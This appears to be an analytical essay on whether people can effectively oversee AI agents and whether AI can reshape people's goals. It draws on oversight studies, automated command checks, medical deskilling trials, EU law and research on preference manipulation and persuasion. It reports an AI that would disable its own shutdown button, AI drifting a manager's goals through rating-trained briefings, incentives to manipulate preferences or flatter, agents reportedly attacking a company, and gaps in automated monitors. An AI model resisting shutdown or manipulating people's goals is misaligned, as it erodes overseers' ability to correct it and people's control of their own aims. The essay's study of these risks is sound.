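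Heitzig and Potham predict that such an AI would limit people's options to a number they can handle, and would ask for confirmation when a mistaken order would be hard to reverse. In one example, where people err 10% of the time, the AI acts after an order and one confirmation. But it would usually disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of the AI's help. It would normally let people pause it, unless they would lose too much power while it was off. Such an AI could therefore fail Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience just when people depended on it most. Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing this dependence by making the AI plan for a small chance that it will break down or turn against people. They have not yet tested the proposal and call for independent attempts to find its faults.

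*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her actions. Its results suggest that training models to follow instructions can conflict with supporting this capacity. For example, if a reviewer asked an AI to make all her decisions, an obedient AI would comply, and she would have fewer occasions to exercise judgement.

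None of the formal measures tests whether a person's choices reflect her own values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, centres its definition of disempowerment on this question. In its example, someone comes under unconscious pressure from an assistant to rank economic needs above environmental protection, or the reverse. A reviewer in a similar conversation might come to see suspicious customers everywhere. She could still pay or refuse any claim, so her empowerment would be unchanged. She would also pass the causal test if she adapted her decisions to her new suspicions.

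## Whether people notice, judge and intervene

A reviewer with the authority to block a bad payment may still let it through because she never saw it. To stop it, she has to notice the problem, judge it correctly and act before the money leaves. These are the sensing, deciding and intervening stages of the control loop. The first limit on all three is how much one person can take in.

### How much one reviewer can handle

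Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A controller chooses a response to each disturbance, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose 12 different faults can occur in a claim, and the reviewer can pay, refuse or refer it. If no response produces the same outcome for two different faults, the claims will end in at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, however well she chooses. In bits, the variety of outcomes is at least log<sub>2</sub> 12 − log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 2. She would need at least 12 responses to bring every claim to the same correct outcome. In a real office, many faults share a remedy, so she would need fewer.

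A reviewer also has to know which fault she faces. Ashby showed that a controller's capacity to receive information limits how much it can regulate. A reviewer who never opens a file can only let it through. Chin and colleagues add that a system can lack variety in time and reach as well as in strength, because it reacts too slowly or can't get to where the trouble is.

Suppose AI agents in the claims office take 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer can examine 60, one a minute. If she picks them at random, she has a 6% chance (60/1,000) of seeing any given harmful action. In the earlier example, where each harmful action caused a loss of 20 units, people had to stop 55% of them for the office to break even. At this pace, the office would need ten reviewers who never made a mistake.

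Random checks are nearly useless against a single disastrous payment, but they work better against faults that recur. If the same fault occurs 49 times, the chance that she sees it at least once is 1 − 0.94<sup>49</sup>, or about 95%. An office can rely on random checks to discover that its AI misreads a policy clause, as long as it can repair the damage afterwards.

### Better ways to choose what to examine

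An automated check could screen all 1,000 actions and send the most suspicious to the reviewer. In the table, 10 of the 1,000 actions are assumed to be harmful, and the performance figures for the check and the summaries are invented for illustration.

| What the reviewer examines in an hour | Chance that she examines a harmful action | What she now depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 60 actions at random | 6% | A complete list of actions |
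| The 60 most suspicious, which include 8 of the 10 harmful ones | 80% | The check, since she never sees the other two |
| The 50 most suspicious, which include the same 8, and 10 of the rest at random | 80% | The check, with about a 1% chance of seeing each harmful action it misses |
| 240 AI summaries of actions chosen at random, a third of which omit the warning sign | 24%, but only 16% with the warning sign visible | The AI that writes the summaries |

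Keeping ten random examinations has little downside and gives the office some evidence about the check. Over a 40-hour week the check would miss 80 harmful actions, and the random sample would contain about one of them, enough to show that the check has gaps but not how large they are. Summaries are harder to test this way, because a reviewer who reads only summaries can't tell what they left out.

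Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often people and an automated check stop dangerous commands. Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each action. 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

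Adding the testers to the check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of them, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116. A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one misses, but these testers mostly caught commands that the check also caught.

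Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer. The testers also weren't protecting their own systems, and an engineer guarding her company's customer database might well do better than 13.6%. But even three times that rate would be less than half the check's rate, so the result is hard to dismiss.

Users of the check come to depend on its rules, which look for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It won't flag an agent that is carefully building the wrong thing. Anthropic supplies both the agent and the check's standard rules, although customers can add their own. A gap in the standard rules would affect every customer at once, whereas tired reviewers miss different things on different days. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, though the user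 may not have reviewed anything for hours.

### What people's approvals show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe, so this figure doesn't show that users have stopped paying attention. Tests with planted commands provide better evidence. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The decline fits what most people would expect, but it is a correlation, and testers who saw more requests may have differed in other ways.

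The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. They seem to save their attention for decisions where it makes more difference. A developer who rejects a bad plan may prevent hundreds of commands by answering one question. However, a sensible plan can still include a command that deletes the wrong files.

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

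Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It had Claude infer from the sessions why people interrupted, and the results partly support this interpretation. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. This is good evidence that approving an action doesn't always mean giving up control. Someone who has turned off approvals may be following the work more closely than someone who repeatedly clicks "yes".

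However, the evidence is observational. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked the product probably left before their 750th session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. The study also doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

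Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. In a claims office, checking whether a refusal is right may take as much knowledge as making the decision. Anthropic acknowledges that in such fields the change from approving to watching may be slower or look different.

### When AI produces more than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

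The company met the target after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

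The absolute numbers changed more than these shares did. If 11% of pull requests had no human review before and 32% of 3.1 times as many had none afterwards, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while silent approvals doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and gave the extra work only what was left of it.

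Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old reviewing may therefore have been unnecessary, or the damage may be of a kind that these measures miss, such as security holes or code that nobody understands well enough to change. The findings rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

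The study's strongest causal evidence concerns output. It compared each developer's work before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, adopting AI immediately raised output by about 12%. Output grew further as developers used AI more, but AI may not have caused that later growth, because productive developers also use AI more. The changes in review are company-wide trends, which don't isolate the cause.

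One correlational result suggests that reviewers were more careful with AI-written code when they did read it. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer from first human review to completion.

### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

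Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI for diagnosis. In experiments with mammograms, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works. Sánchez treats these results as early signals because each comes from a single study or a design with important limits.

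Automation bias can coexist with a large overall benefit. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. Because assignment was random, the higher detection rate in this programme can be attributed to AI support.

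The two findings are compatible because they concern different cases. Suppose a doctor alone is right 85% of the time and the AI 95%. If she always follows the AI, her accuracy rises by ten points, although she catches none of its mistakes. If she could catch 40% of its mistakes without introducing any of her own, her accuracy would reach 97%. A hospital therefore can't tell from an average improvement whether its doctors are still acting as a check on the AI.

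Giving people advice that is better than their own judgement doesn't ensure a good joint decision, because they can fail to use it. In a randomized trial with written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. This evidence is thin, because Sánchez found no other randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, and it concerns an old model.

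Some mistakes are invisible in any single case. When outside researchers tested a hospital model already in use for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor may recognize an absurd warning about one patient, but nobody treating patients one at a time can easily see that the warnings as a whole have become unreliable unless someone collects the results and compares them.

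### Whether people lose the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough may lose the ability to recognize its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres and found that, in colonoscopies performed without AI, they detected adenomas less often after AI became part of routine practice than before. Romańczyk was surprised by the decline and thought over-reliance on AI partly explained it (Rogelberg, 2025).

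*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Polish figures below come from The Decoder and HMP Global Learning Network.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
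| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 used AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection without AI, before exposure | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors became less likely to find something. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could have affected the results. The Norwegian study is larger, but it counted only growths of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed most of the loss if doctors became worse at spotting very small ones. That skill may be the relevant one, because AI mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, including those of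 5 mm or less, in a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews.

The Norwegian study also looked at whether doctors learned from using AI. Less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it, and 36.3% after losing access. The last figure was not a statistically significant improvement on the first. AI helped these doctors while they had it, but there is no clear evidence that they learned anything lasting from it. Deskilling remains a plausible risk in colonoscopy, but the two studies do not settle whether it occurs.

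Research on general problem-solving provides firmer causal evidence. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* describes randomized trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which AI improved people's performance while they had it. Afterwards, they did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. Among those with AI, the 61% who mainly asked for solutions did worse than on their own earlier test, while the 27% who asked for hints and clarification improved. The groups started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the trials' main result. It suggests that an office should look at how its reviewers use AI before deciding how much AI use to allow.

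### AIRIS and the division of thinking

*AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* proposes a framework called AIRIS, which is meant to preserve epistemic agency, a person's capacity to produce, check and take responsibility for their own conclusions. In one of the paper's examples, a graduate student submits a fluent review article written largely by a language model, then struggles to explain its central argument.

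AIRIS separates outsourcing from cognitive offloading. Outsourcing means handing over routine work, such as formatting or looking things up, and is usually harmless. The framework's concern is cognitive offloading, which here means handing over the thinking that would have built the person's understanding. The same task can be either, depending on the person. An experienced claims handler may lose nothing by letting an AI work out which clause applies, while a trainee may lose practice she needs to learn the job.

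The framework lists seven ways joint work with AI can become unstable, including excessive delegation, a growing mismatch between people's confidence and accuracy, and loss of motivation. It proposes five kinds of activity to counteract them: anticipating, interrogating, reflecting, integrating and synthesizing. A claims reviewer might write down her own estimate before seeing the AI's, ask what evidence would change its recommendation, check whether she could defend the decision, compare it with similar claims and then write the reasons herself. A teacher or a program would watch for signs of trouble in how people work, diagnose the likely cause and prompt the matching activity.

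Nobody has yet tested AIRIS as a whole. It offers propositions for future experiments, and its evidence comes from other researchers' studies of particular parts, such as Liu and colleagues' trials. It also cites large-scale evidence that tools that make learners reflect prepare them better for later work without AI than tools that give direct feedback. But it acknowledges that research on generative AI and learning is fragmented and that much of it measures performance only while people still have the AI.

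The framework would also take too much time in the office described above, where a reviewer has one minute for each file and couldn't do even one of the five activities properly. She could go through all five for a few cases a day, which would at least keep her able to recognize an error. After the Polish study, experts proposed similar safeguards: monitoring people's performance, training them, and having them practise regularly without AI.

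### Acting before it is too late

A correct judgement protects someone only if it takes effect before the harm becomes permanent. Suppose a payment leaves the office 30 minutes after the AI authorizes it. The reviewer opens the file after 20 minutes and takes 5 to decide, and the finance department needs another 10 to stop the payment. That adds up to 35 minutes, which is five minutes too late. Even if she decided twice as fast, the payment would already be gone, but holding payments for an hour would leave enough time to stop it.

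Queues make this worse. If the automated check flags 66 actions an hour and a reviewer can handle 60, the backlog grows by six an hour. After eight hours, 48 actions are waiting, and a new warning takes 48 minutes to reach her. A study by He and colleagues found a similar problem at the software company, where the queue for careful human review never returned to its earlier speed. The company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers.

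Long unsupervised runs also delay detection. Most of Claude Code's turns last under a minute, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. An agent taking 1,000 actions an hour would take 750 in that time before a person who waits for the end of the turn checks any of them. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had probably attacked another company in July 2026, even though it had far more expertise than an insurer.

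One answer is to concentrate human review on actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took through its API were irreversible. At that rate, the claims office would have eight such actions an hour, and the reviewer could spend seven minutes on each before it took effect. The rest could go ahead with random checks, and someone could repair mistakes later. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, found a similar concern in online discussions among early users of OpenClaw, software for running one's own AI agents. To these users, control mostly meant permissions, limits and the ability to recover from failures.

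This depends on labelling actions correctly. Claude made Anthropic's estimate by reading the context of each action. What counts as irreversible also varies between businesses. In principle, an insurer can always reverse a refusal letter, but a customer who believes the letter may never appeal.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to stay aware of. It does not require them to approve every action. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces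 or other biometric data. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit, and setting prices for life and health insurance. An AI that settles storm claims would probably not be on the list. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

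Critics argue that duties like these put blame on people who have little influence. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the company behind it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. The 13.6% result fits his first conclusion, and the low responsibility scores that Douer and Meyer calculated for ideal operators fit Elish's concern.

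Anthropic makes a related argument against rules that require people to approve every action. It expects such rules to cause friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its data on planted commands and experienced users support it.

The main reply is that the Act places most of the burden on companies. Developers must build systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An insurer in a field the Act covers could hardly meet that duty if it gave an overseer sixty files an hour and threatened to dismiss her for disagreeing. Abolishing the duty would not give her more influence, and it might leave customers with nobody able to reconsider a decision.

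This reply is persuasive only if someone checks whether oversight works. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Green would instead require public bodies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An office could produce such evidence by planting known errors among its ordinary cases and recording how many its reviewers stop in time. If reviewers stopped 13.6% of the planted errors at sixty files an hour and most of them at ten files an hour, whoever set the pace would be responsible for the difference.

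## How AI can change the goals people set

A reviewer who catches every planted error still works towards the targets her managers set. If the managers choose those targets with an AI's help, the AI can affect the office's goals without disobeying anyone.

Suppose a claims manager starts the year aiming to settle valid claims fairly and within a week. An AI writes her a weekly briefing and suggests targets. Its developers train it on the ratings managers give their briefings, and managers give higher ratings when they have met their targets. The office can measure payout costs every day, but it takes months to learn whether a refusal was fair. Over the year, the briefings begin to put costs first and suggest cost targets, which she is more likely to meet. By December she sets only cost targets. She is pleased with the AI, which has followed every instruction and told her nothing false.

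The manager may have learned something about her business, or she may have drifted towards whatever the briefings made easy. If she drifted, she has lost some control in Chin and colleagues' sense, which includes setting goals. An off switch doesn't help, because she doesn't want to use it. Carey and Everitt's conditions for safe shutdown also permit an AI to manipulate people about anything except shutdown.

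### The argument that serving people's intentions depletes their agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI that does what people intend will tend to leave them with fewer goals to choose from. Their first premise is that people's surroundings partly shape their intentions. An AI that becomes part of those surroundings therefore helps shape the intentions it serves.

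The second premise is that people can't reliably feel when AI is changing their goals. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain predicts the result of an action, compares the prediction with what the person senses, and produces a feeling of control when they match. This comparison helps a person tell whether she moved her own arm, but not whether someone else gave her the idea of moving it. The claims manager would feel in control when she set a cost target and saw costs fall, whoever first thought of the target.

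Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI trained for approval looks for recommendations people will accept, and that simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy than complicated ones. Working out how a recommendation affects everyone's future choices takes a lot of computation, and the AI's objective doesn't reward it. They conclude that options will disappear even if the AI is truthful, understands people's values and doesn't seek power.

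They propose that an AI should evaluate people's agency separately from how well it satisfies their requests. They measure a person's agency at time *t* as

*F*<sub>*t*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(*g*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>),

where *f* gives the value of each available goal *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, including how able the person is to achieve it. A large gain in one goal could hide the loss of the others, so they multiply the new value of any goal that has lost value by a factor *ζ*. Suppose the manager has four goals worth 5 each, for a total of 20. A recommendation raises one to 18 and reduces the others to 1 each. The plain sum rises to 21, but with *ζ* = 0.5 the total is 18 + 1.5 = 19.5, which counts as a loss.

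As written, this penalty fails in the most important case. If the recommendation raises one goal to 21 and eliminates the other three, the total is still 21, because half of zero is zero. Subtracting a penalty for the value lost would fix this. With a penalty of half the 15 units lost, the total would be 13.5.

### What the simulations show

Mitelut and colleagues also simulate how options might disappear. A person chooses repeatedly among four actions that succeed 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% of the time and give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100, so each has an average reward of 1. An AI observes 10,000 random choices and updates its estimate of each action's value. Across ten runs, the actions rank first in its estimates 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively, although all four are equally good on average.

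In the next simulation, how much the person values each action drifts at random, representing the ordinary influence of the world. Without an AI, the person continues to choose all four actions about equally often. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the action it estimates the person values most and also changes how much they value each action. The AI's influence is only 0.5% as large as the random influence, but after 10,000 steps the person almost always chooses the same action. They also receive more reward than without the AI, so a measure of satisfaction would show an improvement.

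A small nudge can matter if it is always in the same direction, because it accumulates while random changes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value is typically about 100 away from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 at every step adds up to 50 over the same 10,000 steps.

Giving the AI only the person's initial values reduces the loss of options but doesn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI can lower any option's value preserves options better, though Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that this result is trivial.

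The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the AI will nudge people's values. Mitelut and colleagues describe loss of agency as a necessary result of optimising for intent, but they build the AI's influence on values into the simulation instead of having the AI learn that changing someone's values is worthwhile. The simulation also leaves out anything that would counter this influence, such as the person getting bored with an option or hearing about another from a friend. It shows that a small, steady influence can overcome a much larger random one, but not that an AI would exert such an influence.

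### Which preferences to satisfy when they change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows when an AI has an incentive to change what people want. In the paper's model, a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions form a state, *θ*, which the AI's actions can alter. Each state has its own reward function, *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, so the same action can be good under one state's reward function and bad under another's.

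In their example, Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. The table gives the totals over three steps, assuming he starts in his natural state and doing nothing is worth zero.

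| Preferences that count | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Current at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show them |
| Final | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Show them |

If the AI is judged by Bob's preferences at each moment, it accepts one bad step to make him easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best possible average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change. For example, a change that loses 100 units of reward once and then gains 1 per step makes up the loss after 100 steps. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this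 objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Counting only final preferences gives the AI even more freedom, because Bob's earlier objections no longer matter. Carroll and colleagues compare this with training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, where flattery can earn a good rating. The claims manager's AI has a similar incentive, because its briefings have already influenced the manager by the time the manager rates them in December.

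Going by Bob's initial preferences gives the more attractive answer here, but only because he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it turns him back. An AI that goes by initial preferences can also change someone. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The AI pushes him to become a poet and then keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

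Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out slow forms of influence, but clickbait works in a single step, and a short-sighted AI ignores the trust it loses later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious objectives allows the AI to act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This resembles non-obstruction, which compares running an AI with shutting it down. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this standard. Under the same standard, a tutor might have to stop teaching algebra if the pupil could come to prefer not learning it.

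The mathematics can't show which changes are good. Suppose the AI encourages someone to exercise, which he dislikes now but would enjoy once he was used to it. The numbers could be the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would want the AI to encourage him.

### What people hand over in real conversations

An incentive to influence people matters only if AI can change what they want. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models screened the conversations and rated the risk that a person would form false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to Claude, or hand over actions that should express their own values.

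Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

In the conversations about moral judgement, people typically asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves had behaved badly. The AI gave a verdict, which they seldom challenged. Asking for a verdict doesn't by itself mean that someone has lost control of their values. The study treats deference as harmful only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values.

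In a separate search for signs that harm had occurred, the researchers found people adopting or acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and acting against their own values in 0.018%. Some people regretted sending messages the AI had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that after someone makes a decision, an assistant can still affect whether and how it is carried out.

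The researchers detected no case in which the AI had actually distorted someone's value judgements, the harm closest to losing control of one's goals. But they could detect this only if the person recognised it within the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely would not regret the change, so the result is weak evidence either way.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which people had adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or judgements received a much smaller share. This supports Carroll and colleagues' concern about training on approval, because people can approve of an influence they haven't noticed.

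The effect on training may be small, though. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers and generated up to 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among them. Choosing the highest-scoring answer neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much.

These figures cover only Claude, and several of the researchers work for Anthropic. The rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the split between moderate and severe is approximate. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

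### Persuasion and how long it lasts

Experiments can show more directly how much an AI changes people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three, an AI or a human tried to change someone's view on a British policy issue. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. In the fourth, the AI competed with professional canvassers to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

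The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans and beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. The table shows effects relative to a neutral conversation.

| Outcome | Persuader | Immediately | At follow-up |
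|---|---|---|---|
| Policy attitudes, after 5 to 10 months | AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| | Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable |
| Donation from a £1 bonus, after about 4.5 months | AI | 21.3 pence | Not detectable |
| | Professional canvassers | 6.6 pence | Not detectable |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

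Changing someone's opinion or donation is different from taking away their ability to set goals. A person who moves 13 points towards a policy can still change their mind, and a donor who gave 21 pence more can refuse next time. To show a lasting loss of that ability, a study would have to find that people could no longer reconsider their goals or had stopped encountering alternatives. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure either, but most of the opinion change had gone when the researchers asked again, which is some evidence against a lasting loss from a few conversations.

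Repeated influence could have different effects from a single conversation. The typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, but the claims manager reads a briefing every week. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. They also paired strangers, and people may trust a familiar colleague more than any AI.

The experiments also show that adjustability serves the people who control the AI, not necessarily the people it talks to. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, and it did. The people it talked to had no control over those instructions and did not know whether their partner was a human or a machine. An insurer could likewise instruct an adjustable AI to persuade customers not to appeal.

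### Whether AI differs from teachers and advertisers

Teachers, friends and advertisers also change people's goals, and even the randomly chosen laypeople in these experiments shifted opinions by 4.7 points. Not every influence on a person's goals can count as a loss of control, because then nobody would ever have had control over their goals.

This objection is right about influence in general. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. If a flood led the manager to decide that a week was too long for a homeless family to wait, an AI that held her to her January goal would do harm.

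The manager's position still differs from a pupil's or a shopper's. An advertiser can make a shopper want a car, but the shopper then drives it and finds out what it is like. The claims AI suggests the manager's targets, helps carry them out, and writes the report on how well they worked, so she has lost the usual way of discovering that advice was bad. A human chief of staff with the same three jobs would raise the same concern. But he would probably serve one manager, while a single model could brief managers at many insurers.

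### Testing four criteria on the claims manager

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes in preference from manipulation. People have proposed several ways to draw this line. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI can shape people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for safeguards such as disclosure, reversibility and people's endorsement on reflection. Mitelut and colleagues add a requirement to preserve people's options.

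**Disclosure.** The insurer could tell the manager that developers trained the AI on managers' ratings, and that this favours targets she is likely to meet. She might then ask for different figures, and an auditor would know what to check. But the briefings could pass this test and still change her goals just as much. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who received advice tailored to their circumstances felt more influenced than others, but recognising this didn't appear to help them resist. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

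**Endorsement on reflection.** If someone asks the manager in December whether she approves of her new goals, she will probably say yes, though in January she would probably have said no. Bob's case raised the same problem. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) suggests that influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal, but it is unclear which goals are the manager's own. Franklin and colleagues emphasise people's preferences about how their preferences change, which suggests asking her in advance. In January, she might say that she would accept a new goal if customers' appeals supported it, but not because it was easier to measure. That answer would count against the change. But it could also bind her to a rule she later had good reason to drop, so it may be best for her to reflect in December, using the appeal files without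 the AI's summary.

One test is whether the change can be reversed. The manager could restore her old target in a minute, and the AI would obey, so she passes unless the insurer has meanwhile dismissed the people who handled appeals. The test catches practical obstacles like this, but it misses the main problem, which is that she no longer wants to go back. It can also rule out good changes. If she met a family ruined by a wrongful refusal, she might never again be able to care only about costs, and few people would call that manipulation.

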